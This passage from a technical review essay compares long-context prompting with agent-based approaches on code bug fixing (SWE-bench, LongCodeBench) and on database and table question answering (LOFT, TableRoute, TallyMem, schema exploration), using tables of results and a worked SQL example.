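The missing test wouldn't be difficult to run. At roughly ten tokens a line, the smallest repositories that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues used come to about 130,000 tokens, and a repository of up to nearly 100,000 lines would fit untrimmed in a current context window. The bugs would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the repositories disguised, because a model that had memorized the project could otherwise name the right file without reading or searching the code.

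## Codebases: fixing the bug

A model that has found the faulty file still has to write a fix that passes the tests. Jiang and colleagues tested this step too, and their scores are the main evidence that one long prompt can do the work of a coding agent. Two other groups ran similar-looking experiments, but their models usually failed.

### From a whole repository to a patch

Jiang and colleagues gave the model the bug report and the trimmed repository in one prompt and asked for a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. They told the model to explain which code is relevant, copy that code word for word, reason about the repair, and then write the change. The model wrote each change as a search-and-replace block, which gives the file's path, the exact lines to find and the lines to replace them with.

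One of their examples concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. A user complained that a long database migration shows no progress on the screen until it ends, because a command that should immediately display waiting output has no effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro started from the migration code, followed it to a class in another file that handles screen output, found that this class lacked the command, and wrote a patch that added it. As with the leap-year bug, the symptom and the fault were in different files.

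The method chose among the eight patches for each issue partly by running the project's existing tests and new tests meant to reproduce the reported fault. It therefore used tools, although the model was never shown the test results.

The table shows resolve rates on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Agentless is the fixed pipeline from the localisation experiment. CodeAct, an agent harness from the open-source project OpenHands, lets the model view files and run commands for up to 60 rounds.

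| Model that wrote the patch | Long prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% (six files chosen by Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 45.2% | 58.0% |

The long prompt got eight attempts per issue and CodeAct got one, though CodeAct could run tests as it went, which partly offset this advantage. CodeAct's 18.8% probably understates what an agent could do with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Agentless solved only 11.0% of the issues when Jiang and colleagues first moved it to that model, and 32.0% after they fixed the way it read the model's output. They don't describe a similar repair to CodeAct.

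With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the long prompt fixed only 15 more of the 500 issues than Agentless did. Jiang and colleagues claim statistical significance for a different measure, the share of issues that at least one of the eight patches fixed, which was 60.2% for the long prompt and 54.0% for Agentless.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest score in the table when it runs in CodeAct, an agent. Claude could not take in a whole repository, so in the test without an agent it received the contents of six files that Gemini had picked, and it scored 9.4 points lower. The CodeAct scores for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from OpenHands, not from Jiang and colleagues. The experiment shows that a long prompt with test-based selection could match or beat two harnesses on the Gemini models of the time, but it doesn't show this for Claude, the best coding model tested.

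### Reasoning, file order and prompt length

Jiang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 of the issues, without the test-based selection.

| Version of the method | Issues solved | Solved by at least one of eight patches |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32% | 50% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 9% | 16% |
| No copying out of the relevant code | 28% | 49% |
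| No index of files | 27% | 44% |
| Comments and documentation left in | 27% | 41% |

Only removing the reasoning had a large effect. Without it, eight attempts solved half as many issues as the normal method solved with one. This fits the proof by Mirtaheri and colleagues that many short answers are a poor substitute for one long chain of reasoning. The instruction to reason probably matters much less today, because reasoning models reason without being told to. In *ReCUBE*, adding such an instruction lowered GPT-5's score by 0.3 points and raised GPT-5 Mini's by 0.6.

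The other differences are four or five issues out of 100, too few to rank these parts of the method. The differences by file position are also too small to rank the positions. In prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of issues when the files that needed changing came first, 28% when they were in random places, and 26% when they came last. Jiang and colleagues call the effect significant, and it runs in the expected direction, but the gap between random and last is only two issues.

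Prompt length had a somewhat clearer effect. Jiang and colleagues put the necessary files first and added other files in order of relevance. As the prompt grew from 100,000 to a million tokens, the share of issues solved fell from 39% to 31%. The shorter prompt already contained everything the model needed, so the extra text alone seems to have reduced the number of issues solved by about a fifth. This drop roughly indicates how much an ideal selection of files would have helped a 2024 model.

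### Two experiments where one prompt mostly failed

Half of *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) is LongSWE-Bench, which has 600 issues from 61 Python repositories, with 100 issues at each of six prompt lengths. Each prompt contains the files that the developers' fix changed, plus random files from the same repository as filler, so the benchmark tests selected context. The model has to answer with a *diff*, a standard patch format in which each block of changes starts with a header giving line numbers and line counts. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

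| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The fall in Claude's score from 29% to 3% is the paper's headline result, but it is an unreliable measure of the effect of length. Each prompt length was tested on different issues, so the longer prompts may also contain harder bugs. Anthropic also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a window of 200,000 tokens, not the 256,000 that Rando and colleagues list, so some of the longest prompts may not have fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides better evidence, since its score was steady up to 256,000 tokens and then dropped by more than two thirds.

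The other half of the benchmark, LongCodeQA, asks multiple-choice questions about a full repository, such as why a function behaves as it does. Rando and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. Prompt length made little difference to the same models' scores. As the prompt grew from 32,000 to a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 75.2% to 69.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 67.3% to 66.0% and GPT-4.1 from 72.6% to 80.0%. Multiple-choice questions are easier than repairs, and random guessing would score 25%. Still, these scores make it unlikely that GPT-4.1 failed at nearly every repair because it couldn't follow the code.

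*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each prompt contained 64,000 tokens of code that matched the bug report in a keyword search, plus any file from the correct fix that the search had missed. Given one attempt, GPT-5-nano solved none of the issues and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%.

Raju and colleagues also ran models as agents in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model works only through shell commands. GPT-5-nano solved 31% of the issues, DeepSeek-R1-0528 30.3% and Qwen3-32B 15.2%. Only GPT-5-nano has scores for both the long-prompt and agent tests, because they lacked the computing power to run the other two on long prompts and report no agent score for Qwen3-Coder.

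Most of the agents' trajectories were under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, less than half the length of the single prompts, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents do well by splitting the work into short steps and that a high agent score is weak evidence that a model uses long context well. The second conclusion seems right for these runs. But they acknowledge that the failed runs may have been longer because the issues were harder. Trajectory length also varies between set-ups. Jiang and colleagues report that CodeAct's trajectories averaged 77,700 tokens on the same benchmark.

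### Why the scores are so far apart

The strength of the models can't explain the gap between these results. Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro solved 5% and 7% of the LongSWE-Bench issues at a million tokens. With Jiang and colleagues' method, without test-based selection, they solved 32% and 51% of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Likewise, GPT-5-nano had both the best and the worst score in the study by Raju and colleagues. Within a given method, a stronger model does raise the score. With the whole repository in the prompt, the four models that Jiang and colleagues tried scored from 15% to 51%.

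Prompt length can't be the main cause either. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 39% of issues with 100,000-token prompts in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, but 1% with 32,000-token prompts on LongSWE-Bench.

Making several attempts and selecting among them by tests helps, but even a perfect selector can solve only the issues that at least one of the eight patches fixes. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that share was 50% on the 100 issues, compared with 32% without selection. The actual gain from selecting by tests must be smaller than that 18-point difference, but it can't be calculated because the 38.0% with selection comes from all 500 issues and the 32% without it from only 100. Even without selection, solving 32% or 51% of issues is far above the results of the other two experiments.

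It is harder to assess how the contents of the prompts affected the scores. Every prompt in the two low-scoring experiments contained the correct files, as did nearly every prompt in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. LongSWE-Bench used random files as distractors, which should be the easiest to ignore. Raju and colleagues chose code by keyword search, so it resembled the bug report and may have misled the models, as look-alike documents did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The bugs also differ. Rando and colleagues used their own set of issues, which may be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. Harder bugs are less likely to explain the low scores that Raju and colleagues found, because they drew on the same benchmark as Jiang and colleagues.

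The instructions explain part of the gap for older models. Rando and colleagues described the task and showed an example patch, but didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 9% of issues without such a request, not far from its 5% on LongSWE-Bench. The missing request can't explain the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5-nano, which reason without being told to.

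The format of the answer is the most likely remaining explanation. A search-and-replace block requires the model to copy a few lines exactly. A diff also requires it to count lines correctly, and the programs that apply diffs usually reject one whose counts are wrong, even if the repair itself is good. When Raju and colleagues read the failed answers, they found a GPT-5-nano patch for the plotting library Matplotlib whose header had line numbers that didn't match the lines that followed. Other patches tried to change files that don't exist. An agent normally edits the file directly and sees an error message if the edit fails.

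GPT-4.1 solved only 1% or 2% of issues at every length, so it too probably has a problem unrelated to length. Such problems can lower scores a lot. Fixing how Agentless's output was read almost tripled its score with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But format can't explain all the failures, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about a quarter of the LongSWE-Bench issues at moderate lengths while writing diffs.

No published experiment seems to change only the format of the edit. Neither Rando and colleagues nor Raju and colleagues report how many patches failed before the tests could run. If most did, their scores mainly measure how well models count lines. The agents in Raju and colleagues' study differed from the single prompt in at least four ways: the format of the edit, the number of steps, the chance to run tests and the amount of text. Their conclusion that one-shot repair at 64,000 tokens exceeds the reasoning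 capacity of current models is therefore too strong.

### How much the right files help

If agents failed mainly because they didn't find the right files, telling them which files those are should fix most of their failures. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) tested this on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with three open models, also in mini-SWE-agent. In one condition, the agent received only the bug report. In two others, a small model first explored the repository and suggested files. In the last, the agent received, as hints, the names of the files the developers had changed, but could still look elsewhere.

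| Model | No hints | Files suggested by Qwen4B | Files suggested by Gemma4E4B | Correct files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4% | 41.2% | 43.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 53.4% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| All three | 44.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 52.4% |

The correct names raised the overall score by 7.7 points. Without hints, the agents failed on 55.3% of attempts, so the names removed about one failure in seven. Hints from small models produced more than half of this gain, even though those models put a correct file first only 61% to 65% of the time.

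Success also varied a lot from run to run. With the correct names, 230 failures turned into successes, but 114 successes turned into failures. Better information shouldn't cause that many new failures, so many of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance. Al Awad and Ivanov ran each condition only once, a limitation they acknowledge.

A stronger hint gives a similar result. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three repair pipelines, all using DeepSeek-V3, the exact lines that needed changing for the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark. The share of issues fixed rose from 28.0% to 40.3% for Agentless, from 29.3% to 43.0% for KGCompass, which uses a map of how parts of the code are connected, and from 32.7% to 39.0% for ExpeRepair, which uses a store of past repairs. When a pipeline found the right lines unaided,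 it fixed the bug only 35% to 46% of the time.

How the prompt presented the lines mattered as much as which lines it contained. Agentless's score rose from 37.0% to 51.0% when Zhao and colleagues replaced its own prompt with a standard one containing the same correct lines.

They also tested whether more code helps once the model has the right lines. They sampled ten patches per issue and counted an issue as solved if any of them worked. Agentless solved 51.0%. Adding related code and its connections from KGCompass raised this to 60.7%, while the same amount of filler text left it at 51.0%. Material from a different bug in the same repository lowered it to 49.3%. In a longer prompt that combined two sources, the score was 60.0% with material from the right bug and 21.0% with material from the wrong one. Surrounding code that the developers didn't change therefore helps the model write a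 patch. A full-context prompt would include that code, but also a great deal of code that concerns other problems.

*ReCUBE* compares the two approaches more directly. A model must rebuild a file whose function bodies have been removed, and it solves the task if the new file passes every test. The repositories were created after January 2025, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The full-context prompts averaged 71,000 tokens. Some of the agents had extra tools that show which other files use the missing code.

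| Model and context window | Full context | Agent | Agent with code-map tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small, 131K | 21.8% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, 256K | 25.3% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, 400K | 33.4% | 31.2% | 38.8% |

The designers suggest that the advantage of plain exploration shrinks, and then reverses, as context windows grow. That is a guess, because they tested only three models, which differ in much more than window size, and GPT-5 Mini's lead with full context is only about eight tasks out of 366. On a set of larger repositories, GPT-5 Mini passed 55.9% of the tests on average with full context and 54.5% as an agent, which is practically a tie. Devstral Small scored 13.7% with full context and 33.7% as an agent, mainly because 39% of the prompts were too long for its window.

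The last column is more informative because the full prompt already contained every file that uses the missing code, yet GPT-5 Mini did better when a tool pointed those files out. Having the text in the prompt didn't guarantee that the model would connect those files to the missing code.

A small study in April 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine real bugs in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. An engineer writing for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gave the agent a description of each bug and five minutes to fix it. The agent worked with a search index, a local copy of the code, or both. It often found the right files but fixed only part of the problem.

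In one case, two processes could try to create the same directory, and one of them would get an error. The developers' fix passed the error up to the calling function and changed that function to tolerate it. All three versions of the agent suppressed the error where it arose. In another case, the code sorted the same records in two places, and the agent that had only the search index corrected only one. When the bug report named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, all three versions did well.

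The engineer calls this a problem of scope, because the agent stops once the visible fault seems fixed, without checking what else has to change. A long prompt might help with something like the second sorting function, which would at least be in the prompt. But Kubernetes runs to millions of lines, far too many for one prompt. The evidence is also thin, because the report gives times and token counts but no scores for the quality of the fixes, and the developers' own patch, which served as the standard, isn't the only possible solution.

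### Agent scores in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled company-reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Fable 5 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8. These are agent scores, and the best result from a single long prompt is still Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50.8%. Most of that difference must come from the models, which are at least a year newer. The only single-prompt repair scores from 2026 seem to come from Raju and colleagues, who tested two small models.

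In Jiang and colleagues' results, the long prompt's advantage seems to shrink with newer models. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, its lead over CodeAct fell from 19.2 points to 4.4, and its lead over Agentless fell from 6.0 to 3.0. With Claude 3.7, the agent was ahead. Newer models may be better at using tools, so that agents gain more from each generation. But this is weak evidence of a trend, because it rests on two Gemini models and a harness that didn't suit the older one.

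The 95% scores also call for caution. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The Chinese edition of its announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), says that OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Mythos 5 failed only about 23 tasks, so it must have passed about 60 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, through luck or skill, but it may also have remembered the original fixes.

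On SWE-bench Pro, R&D World reports scores of 80.3% for Mythos 5, 80.0% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they let incomplete fixes through. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

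SWE-bench Pro would still be a much harder test for a single prompt. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified change an average of 14.3 lines in 1.25 files. In a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, they change an average of 145.5 lines in 3.4 files, spread over about ten places, although the bug reports are hardly any longer. Suppose a model answering a single prompt gets each of ten edits right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, and unlike an agent, it could not correct a wrong edit.

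## Databases: reading whole tables instead of running queries

An agent can often answer a question about a database in one step, whereas fixing a bug takes many. It writes a query, and the *database engine*, the program that stores the tables and runs queries on them, returns the answer. A model that has the tables in its prompt but no engine has to work out the answer by reading them.

### What a database engine does

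People and agents usually write queries in SQL, a language for describing which data to return. The invented table below lists eight referrals. In each row, the referrer brought in the customer and earns commission at the given rate while the referral is active.

| Row | Referrer | Customer | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eli | Dev | 0.20 | active |
| 2 | Cara | Gil | 0.12 | active |
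| 3 | Finn | Hana | 0.15 | inactive |
| 4 | Ben | Cara | 0.08 | active |
| 5 | Ivy | Eli | 0.10 | active |
| 6 | Gil | Hana | 0.10 | active |
| 7 | Dev | Gil | 0.12 | active |
| 8 | Ana | Cara | 0.05 | active |

A query combines a few basic operations:

- A *filter* keeps the rows that meet a condition. Filtering for active referrals removes row 3 and leaves seven rows.
- A *join* matches rows that share a value. If the engine joins this table to itself wherever the referrer in one row is the customer in another, it finds, for example, that Cara brought in Gil (row 2), who brought in Hana (row 6).
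- An *aggregate* reduces many rows to one figure, such as a count, a sum or an average. The average rate of the seven active referrals is 0.11.
- *Recursion* repeats a join on its own results until it finds no more rows.

### One recursive query in full

Suppose the question is who stands at the top of Hana's chain of referrers. Only active referrals count. If a customer has several active referrers, the chain follows the one with the highest rate, and if the rates are equal, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. This query finds the answer:

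```sql
WITH RECURSIVE
ranked AS (
  SELECT referrer, customer,
         ROW_NUMBER() OVER (
           PARTITION BY customer
           ORDER BY rate DESC, referrer
         ) AS choice
  FROM referrals
  WHERE status = 'active'
),
walk AS (
  SELECT referrer, 1 AS hop
  FROM ranked
  WHERE customer = 'Hana' AND choice = 1
  UNION ALL
  SELECT ranked.referrer, walk.hop + 1
  FROM walk
  JOIN ranked ON ranked.customer = walk.referrer
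  WHERE ranked.choice = 1
)
SELECT referrer FROM walk
ORDER BY hop DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The part named `ranked` drops the inactive referral and numbers each customer's remaining referrers in order of preference. The part named `walk` starts with Hana's preferred referrer, looks up that person's preferred referrer, and repeats the lookup until it finds nobody. The last two lines return the last person it found.

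| Hop | Customer | Active referrers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hana | Gil (0.10) | Gil |
| 2 | Gil | Cara (0.12), Dev (0.12) | Cara, by alphabet |
| 3 | Cara | Ben (0.08), Ana (0.05) | Ben, by rate |
| 4 | Ben | none | stop |

The answer is Ben. If the query ranked the referrers before removing the inactive ones, Finn would rank first for Hana and then be removed, and the query would return nothing. A loop in the data would make the query run forever, so a careful author limits the number of hops.

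A model that reads the table has to make the same choices. It finds Hana among the customers in rows 3 and 6. Row 3 has the higher rate but is inactive, so the model uses row 6, which leads to Gil. Gil is in rows 2 and 7 with equal rates, so the next person is Cara. Cara is in rows 4 and 8, and row 4 has the higher rate, which leads to Ben. Ben is not among the customers. That is easy to confirm in eight rows, but in 10,000 the model has to check every row without missing one.

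Each possible mistake leads to a plausible name. A model that misses the word "inactive" returns Finn, who has no referrer in the table. One that breaks the tie the wrong way goes from Dev to Eli and returns Ivy, and one that mixes up the rates in rows 4 and 8 returns Ana. The user can't tell any of these from the right answer without repeating the steps.

### Compounding errors and the size limit

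Errors accumulate along a chain of hops, as they do over the ten edits of a large code fix. If a reader gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a wrong turn never leads back to the right path, its chance of a correct answer after $k$ hops is $p^k$. Over ten hops, 95% accuracy per hop gives the same 60% as in the code fix, and 98% gives 82%. Getting nine out of ten such chains right takes about 99% per hop. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because branches can rejoin further up and a reasoning model can go back and check its steps. Still, the model has to keep taking correct steps until the chain ends, as in the link lists of GraphWalks.

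A correct query avoids this problem because it works as well for a chain of 300 people as for a chain of three, though a model may well write the wrong query.

Size is a harder limit. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, collected over 10,000 tables to make training tasks and found an average of 5.2 tokens per cell. At that rate, a ten-column row takes 52 tokens, so a million-token prompt holds about 19,000 rows, with no room left for the model's reasoning. A two-column table could have about 96,000 rows. An online shop's table of a million orders in ten columns would take 52 million tokens.

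Many test tables exceed this limit. In one question set used in *TableRouter* (2026), 23 of the 52 tables have at least 10,000 rows, and seven have more than 100,000.

### A published example with a missing step

*ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) turns the records of successful agents into long prompts for training. One example is a referral question much like the one about Hana. The task is to find the person at the top of a user's chain, counting only active referrals in the East region with a level of at least 3, and following the higher commission rate at each step, with ties broken alphabetically. The agent originally answered with a recursive query, but the training prompt contains the whole table instead.

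The query they print retrieves the commission rate but never uses it to choose between referrers, as the rule requires. It follows every referral that passes the filters and returns whoever is the most steps above the user. On the invented table, such a query would return Ivy, who is four steps above Hana, instead of Ben, who is three steps above her.

The query and the rule always agree if nobody in the chain has more than one qualifying referrer. If the chain branches, they still agree as long as the person the rule leads to is the only one at the greatest distance. If two people tie for the greatest distance, the database engine may return either.

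Su and colleagues label the example as abridged and omit most of the table's rows, so the agent's real query may have included the missing step. The published answer may also be right without that step if the table has no branches. But then the task is easier than its wording suggests, because a model reading the table can ignore the rates and still answer correctly.

The same work gives a rough idea of how hard such tables are to read. When Su and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking the full contents of every table the agents had queried, it answered about 50% of the questions correctly, compared with nearly all of the web-search questions when the pages were in the prompt. The agents had answered every database question correctly with queries, but only because the researchers discarded failed runs, so the gap between 50% and 100% overstates the advantage of querying.

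### LOFT's database questions

The earliest matched comparison is in LOFT (2024). Lee, Chen and colleagues took questions from the existing datasets Spider, which has single questions, and SParC, which has series of related questions and gives credit only if every answer in a series is right. They pasted each database into the prompt as comma-separated text, about 111,000 tokens on average. For comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote SQL queries for the same questions, and a database engine ran them.

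| Model and method | Spider | SParC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading the tables | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus, reading the tables | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, reading the tables | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, writing SQL | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The two Gemini rows are the most useful, because the model is the same. Having an engine nearly doubled its score on Spider.

Questions that needed an average were the hardest for Gemini, while counting was relatively easy. Conditions that required an exact match, such as a city name, were also easier than conditions such as "more than 500". When asked for the total of all invoices from Chicago, Gemini listed eight invoices whose amounts add up to 45.60, but gave the total as 36.6. In another example, it correctly named 2006 as the year with the most courses, with a count of 41 against 40 for 2007. If it had missed two of the 2006 courses, it would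 have named the wrong year.

A current reasoning model probably wouldn't make the addition error, because it can easily add eight numbers. But models still miss rows in newer tests.

### Newer tests of reading tables

Two studies found that accuracy fell as tables grew, well before the context window was full. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B declined steadily as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, and fastest beyond about 35,000 to 50,000. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on long tables was only 28.9% with fully structured data and 27.1% with semi-structured data. Systems that write SQL did best on long structured tables but very badly on semi-structured ones, because a database engine can't filter or add up values written inside sentences.

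Accuracy depends on the type of question as well as the length of the table. In *TableRoute*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) gave several models full Wikipedia tables and found that accuracy fell most steeply on questions that required aggregation or arithmetic. On other questions it fell less, or less evenly. Accuracy also began to fall at different table sizes for different models. A single rule such as "read any table below 50,000 tokens" would therefore suit some models and questions but not others.

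Reading the whole table isn't always the worse choice when it fits in the prompt. On a set of longer tables, GPT-4o-mini answered 58.1% of questions correctly from the full table and 54.7% from a version cut down to the rows and columns that seemed relevant. The two methods failed on some different questions, so picking the better one for each question would have raised the score to 69.1%. When the model chose the method itself, it scored 60.4%.

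The clearest recent comparison uses a small table of 159 cancer trials with 32 columns. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked 1,500 questions that combine a database task with one a database can't do. For example, a question might ask for all trials in small cell lung cancer, with each drug classified by the molecule it targets. The table gives the drug's name but not its target. All the methods used the same open 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B.

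| Method | Exactly the right trials | Relevant trials found | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table in the prompt | 46.1% | 90.5% | 35.5% |
| Rows chosen by a retriever | 44.0% | 87.6% | 35.1% |
| Rows chosen by a query | 84.3% | 99.3% | 67.0% |

The full-table prompts used 28,500 tokens per question, a small fraction of a current context window, but the model still missed about one relevant trial in ten. At that rate, most long lists would be incomplete. The system that used queries needed 8,600 tokens per question.

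The last row of the table shows the researchers' own system, FD-SCoPE, which has other advantages, such as a separate step that plans how to work out each missing value. They therefore also tested a version that differed only in having the model, rather than a query, choose the rows. On 304 questions, the share of fully correct answers fell from 66.8% to 37.8%, so choosing the rows by query accounts for much of the lead. Roy Choudhury and colleagues add that a doctor can see and correct a wrong classification because it appears beside the drug's name, but nobody can see that a trial is missing from the answer.

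On 1,500 simpler questions about values that are in the table, every query FD-SCoPE wrote ran without error, but only 58.9% returned exactly the right result. The study doesn't show how well a large commercial model would read the table. A stronger model would probably miss fewer than one row in ten, but it would also write better queries.

### The model specifies and a program counts

In *executable aggregation*, a model decides which rows matter and what to do with them, and a program does the counting, adding or sorting. The program is usually a SQL query, but the method also works on records that don't start out as a table. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applied it to long logs of an agent's actions to answer questions such as how often the agent opened a drawer.

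The paper introducing TallyMem first measured how well a model counts by reading. On 20 logs that fitted in the prompt in full, Qwen3-32B answered a counting question correctly every time when there were about 14 events to count on average, but only 80% of the time when there were about 53. TallyMem turns the log into a table with one row per step. For each question, the model writes a short specification giving the range of steps, the kind of event and the operation, and a program carries it out on every row.

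On 645 generated questions, TallyMem got 93.8% right. The same model got 82.8% right when it read selected parts of the log and had a simple keyword-triggered counter. On 776 questions about the histories of code repositories, TallyMem scored 49.0%, against 39.2% for reading as much of the history as fitted. On AMA-Bench, a general test of 2,496 questions about agents' logs, TallyMem led reading selected parts by only 1.3 points, even with an extra step that decides when to show the model the computed result. Without that step, the lead was 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant. The specification step produced a usable result for only 804 of those questions, since many don't ask for a count.

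When a program does the counting, many of the remaining mistakes come from the specification, the instructions it follows. With specifications the researchers wrote by hand, the system answered 99.2% of the generated questions correctly, excluding those about events its table doesn't record. In another test, 51 of the 104 errors they traced to the system came from a wrong specification. In one case, a filter for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". These mistakes are easier to check than a miscount because the result includes the filter and the step numbers it counted.

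TableRoute's error analysis supports the same conclusion. Wang, Gan and Qi examined 200 wrong answers about tables too large for the context window, where a model has to use a program. In 52% of them, the model had linked the question to the wrong column or value, and another 41% were failures in the program or in cutting the table down. Among 200 wrong answers about long tables that did fit, 28% were calculation errors and 26% came from failing to find the relevant data. A program can largely prevent both kinds of error.

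For very large tables, there is no full-context score to compare with. *TableRouter* (a different system from TableRoute) builds a short prompt with evidence for each question. On 72 questions about two tables of more than 100,000 rows, it scored between 47.2% and 61.1% with three models, compared with 26.4% to 33.3% for the best competing methods. A simpler method, which cuts the table off when the prompt is full, used at least nine times as many tokens as TableRouter. With so few questions and tables, this is weak evidence about large tables in general.

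### Putting the schema in the prompt

Even when a database engine runs the query, a model needs to know what is in the database to write it. A *schema* lists a database's tables with their columns, data types and links to one another. Most systems that turn questions into SQL put the full schema in the prompt, while others let an agent explore the database, for example by listing a table's columns or looking at a few rows. The engine runs the query in both cases, so whether the full schema makes exploration unnecessary is a separate question from whether a model can read the data itself.

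The size limit is much less strict for schemas, which grow with the number of columns, not rows. In *SQLong*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fitted about 725 tables, each with three sample rows, into a 128,000-token prompt. At that rate, a million tokens would hold more than 5,000 tables.

Long schemas still lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues added tables from other databases to the schemas in existing tests, and trained two small models on prompts lengthened the same way, up to 32,000 tokens. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's queries returned the right result on Spider-test, one of the tests.

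| Training | Original schema | Padded to 8K | Padded to 24K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 80.4% | 69.9% | 59.0% |
| Ordinary and padded examples | 81.8% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

The irrelevant tables lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 21 points and the specially trained model's by 9.5. Across the 45 padded test sets, training on padded schemas raised accuracy by 11 points on average, and the resulting models beat versions with around 70 billion parameters by 6 points. The padding is probably easier to ignore than the clutter in a real company's database, which may have several outdated copies of the customer table. The researchers also didn't compare their models with systems that search the schema, so their results show only that training makes full schemas less harmful.

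*AutoLink* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that explores a database's schema instead of reading all of it. The agent starts with the table names and the columns that best match the question. It can then search for more columns, run small queries and try out a full one, for up to ten rounds. The paper reports *strict recall*, the share of questions for which the final selection includes every column that the reference query uses. On BIRD, whose databases average 80 columns, AutoLink reached 97.4%, against 93.3% for the best method that reads the full schema. On Spider 2.0-Lite, with over 800 columns per database, AutoLink reached 91.2%, against 64.0%. On databases with more than 3,000 columns, it stayed near 90% while every other method fell below 40%.

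A prompt with the full schema includes every column by definition. The methods compared with AutoLink lost columns when they asked a model to pick the relevant ones, and AutoLink also kept about three times as many columns as the full-schema methods on the larger databases. The gap in how many final queries were right was much smaller. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the queries for Spider 2.0-Lite, AutoLink got 34.9% right and RSL-SQL, a method that reads the full schema, got 30.5%, although their strict recall was 91.2% and 52.0%. Another method, LinkAlign, got 33.1% right with a strict recall of 36.4%. Finding the columns was evidently not the main difficulty for these 2025 models.

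The most direct test is in *TRUST-SQL* (2026). Jian, Zhang and colleagues trained small models to explore a database they know nothing about, commit to a list of relevant tables and columns, write a query and check its result. Then they gave the same models the full schema at the start, as if it were the result of a first exploration. The scores below are for BIRD.

| Model | Schema unknown | Full schema given |
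|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.3% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| TRUST-SQL 4B | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| TRUST-SQL 8B | 65.8% | 65.5% |

The full schema helped the smaller untrained model a lot, but made almost no difference to the models that had learned to explore. On the other four test sets, the schema changed the trained models' scores by between −2.4 and +2.3 points. So exploration can replace the full schema, but these results don't show the reverse, because the models could still query the database after receiving the schema.

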